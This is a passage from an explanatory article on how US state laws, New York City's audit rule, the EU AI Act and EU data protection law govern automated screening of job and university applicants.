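| Connecticut | SB 5 | October 1, 2026; notice duties from October 1, 2027 | an employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | signed May 14, 2026 | replaces the state's 2024 AI act |

Colorado's 2024 act would have required employers to take "reasonable care" against discrimination from the end of June 2026, but legislators replaced it before then. Mills describes the replacement as imposing the same duty. An employer should check the text of the new act to confirm the duty and the date it applies.

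New York City's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so David's rejection would not show up in it. Repeated violations carry fines of up to $1,500 each, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. State auditors found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective. Connecticut's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias tests, but the tests do not guarantee protection.

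### The EU AI Act and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or decide admission to education. Whoever builds such a system, including a university that develops its own score, has to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. An employer that buys one has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A minimum grade set by a person is not AI under the Act, so only discrimination law applies to it.

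The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest, so employers should confirm the current date in the amended text.

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Having a human approve every result may not be enough to avoid those restrictions. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people tend to follow a computer's advice and may lack the time or skill to question it. If a professor sees only the candidates who score above 95, the outcome for the rest depends on the score alone.
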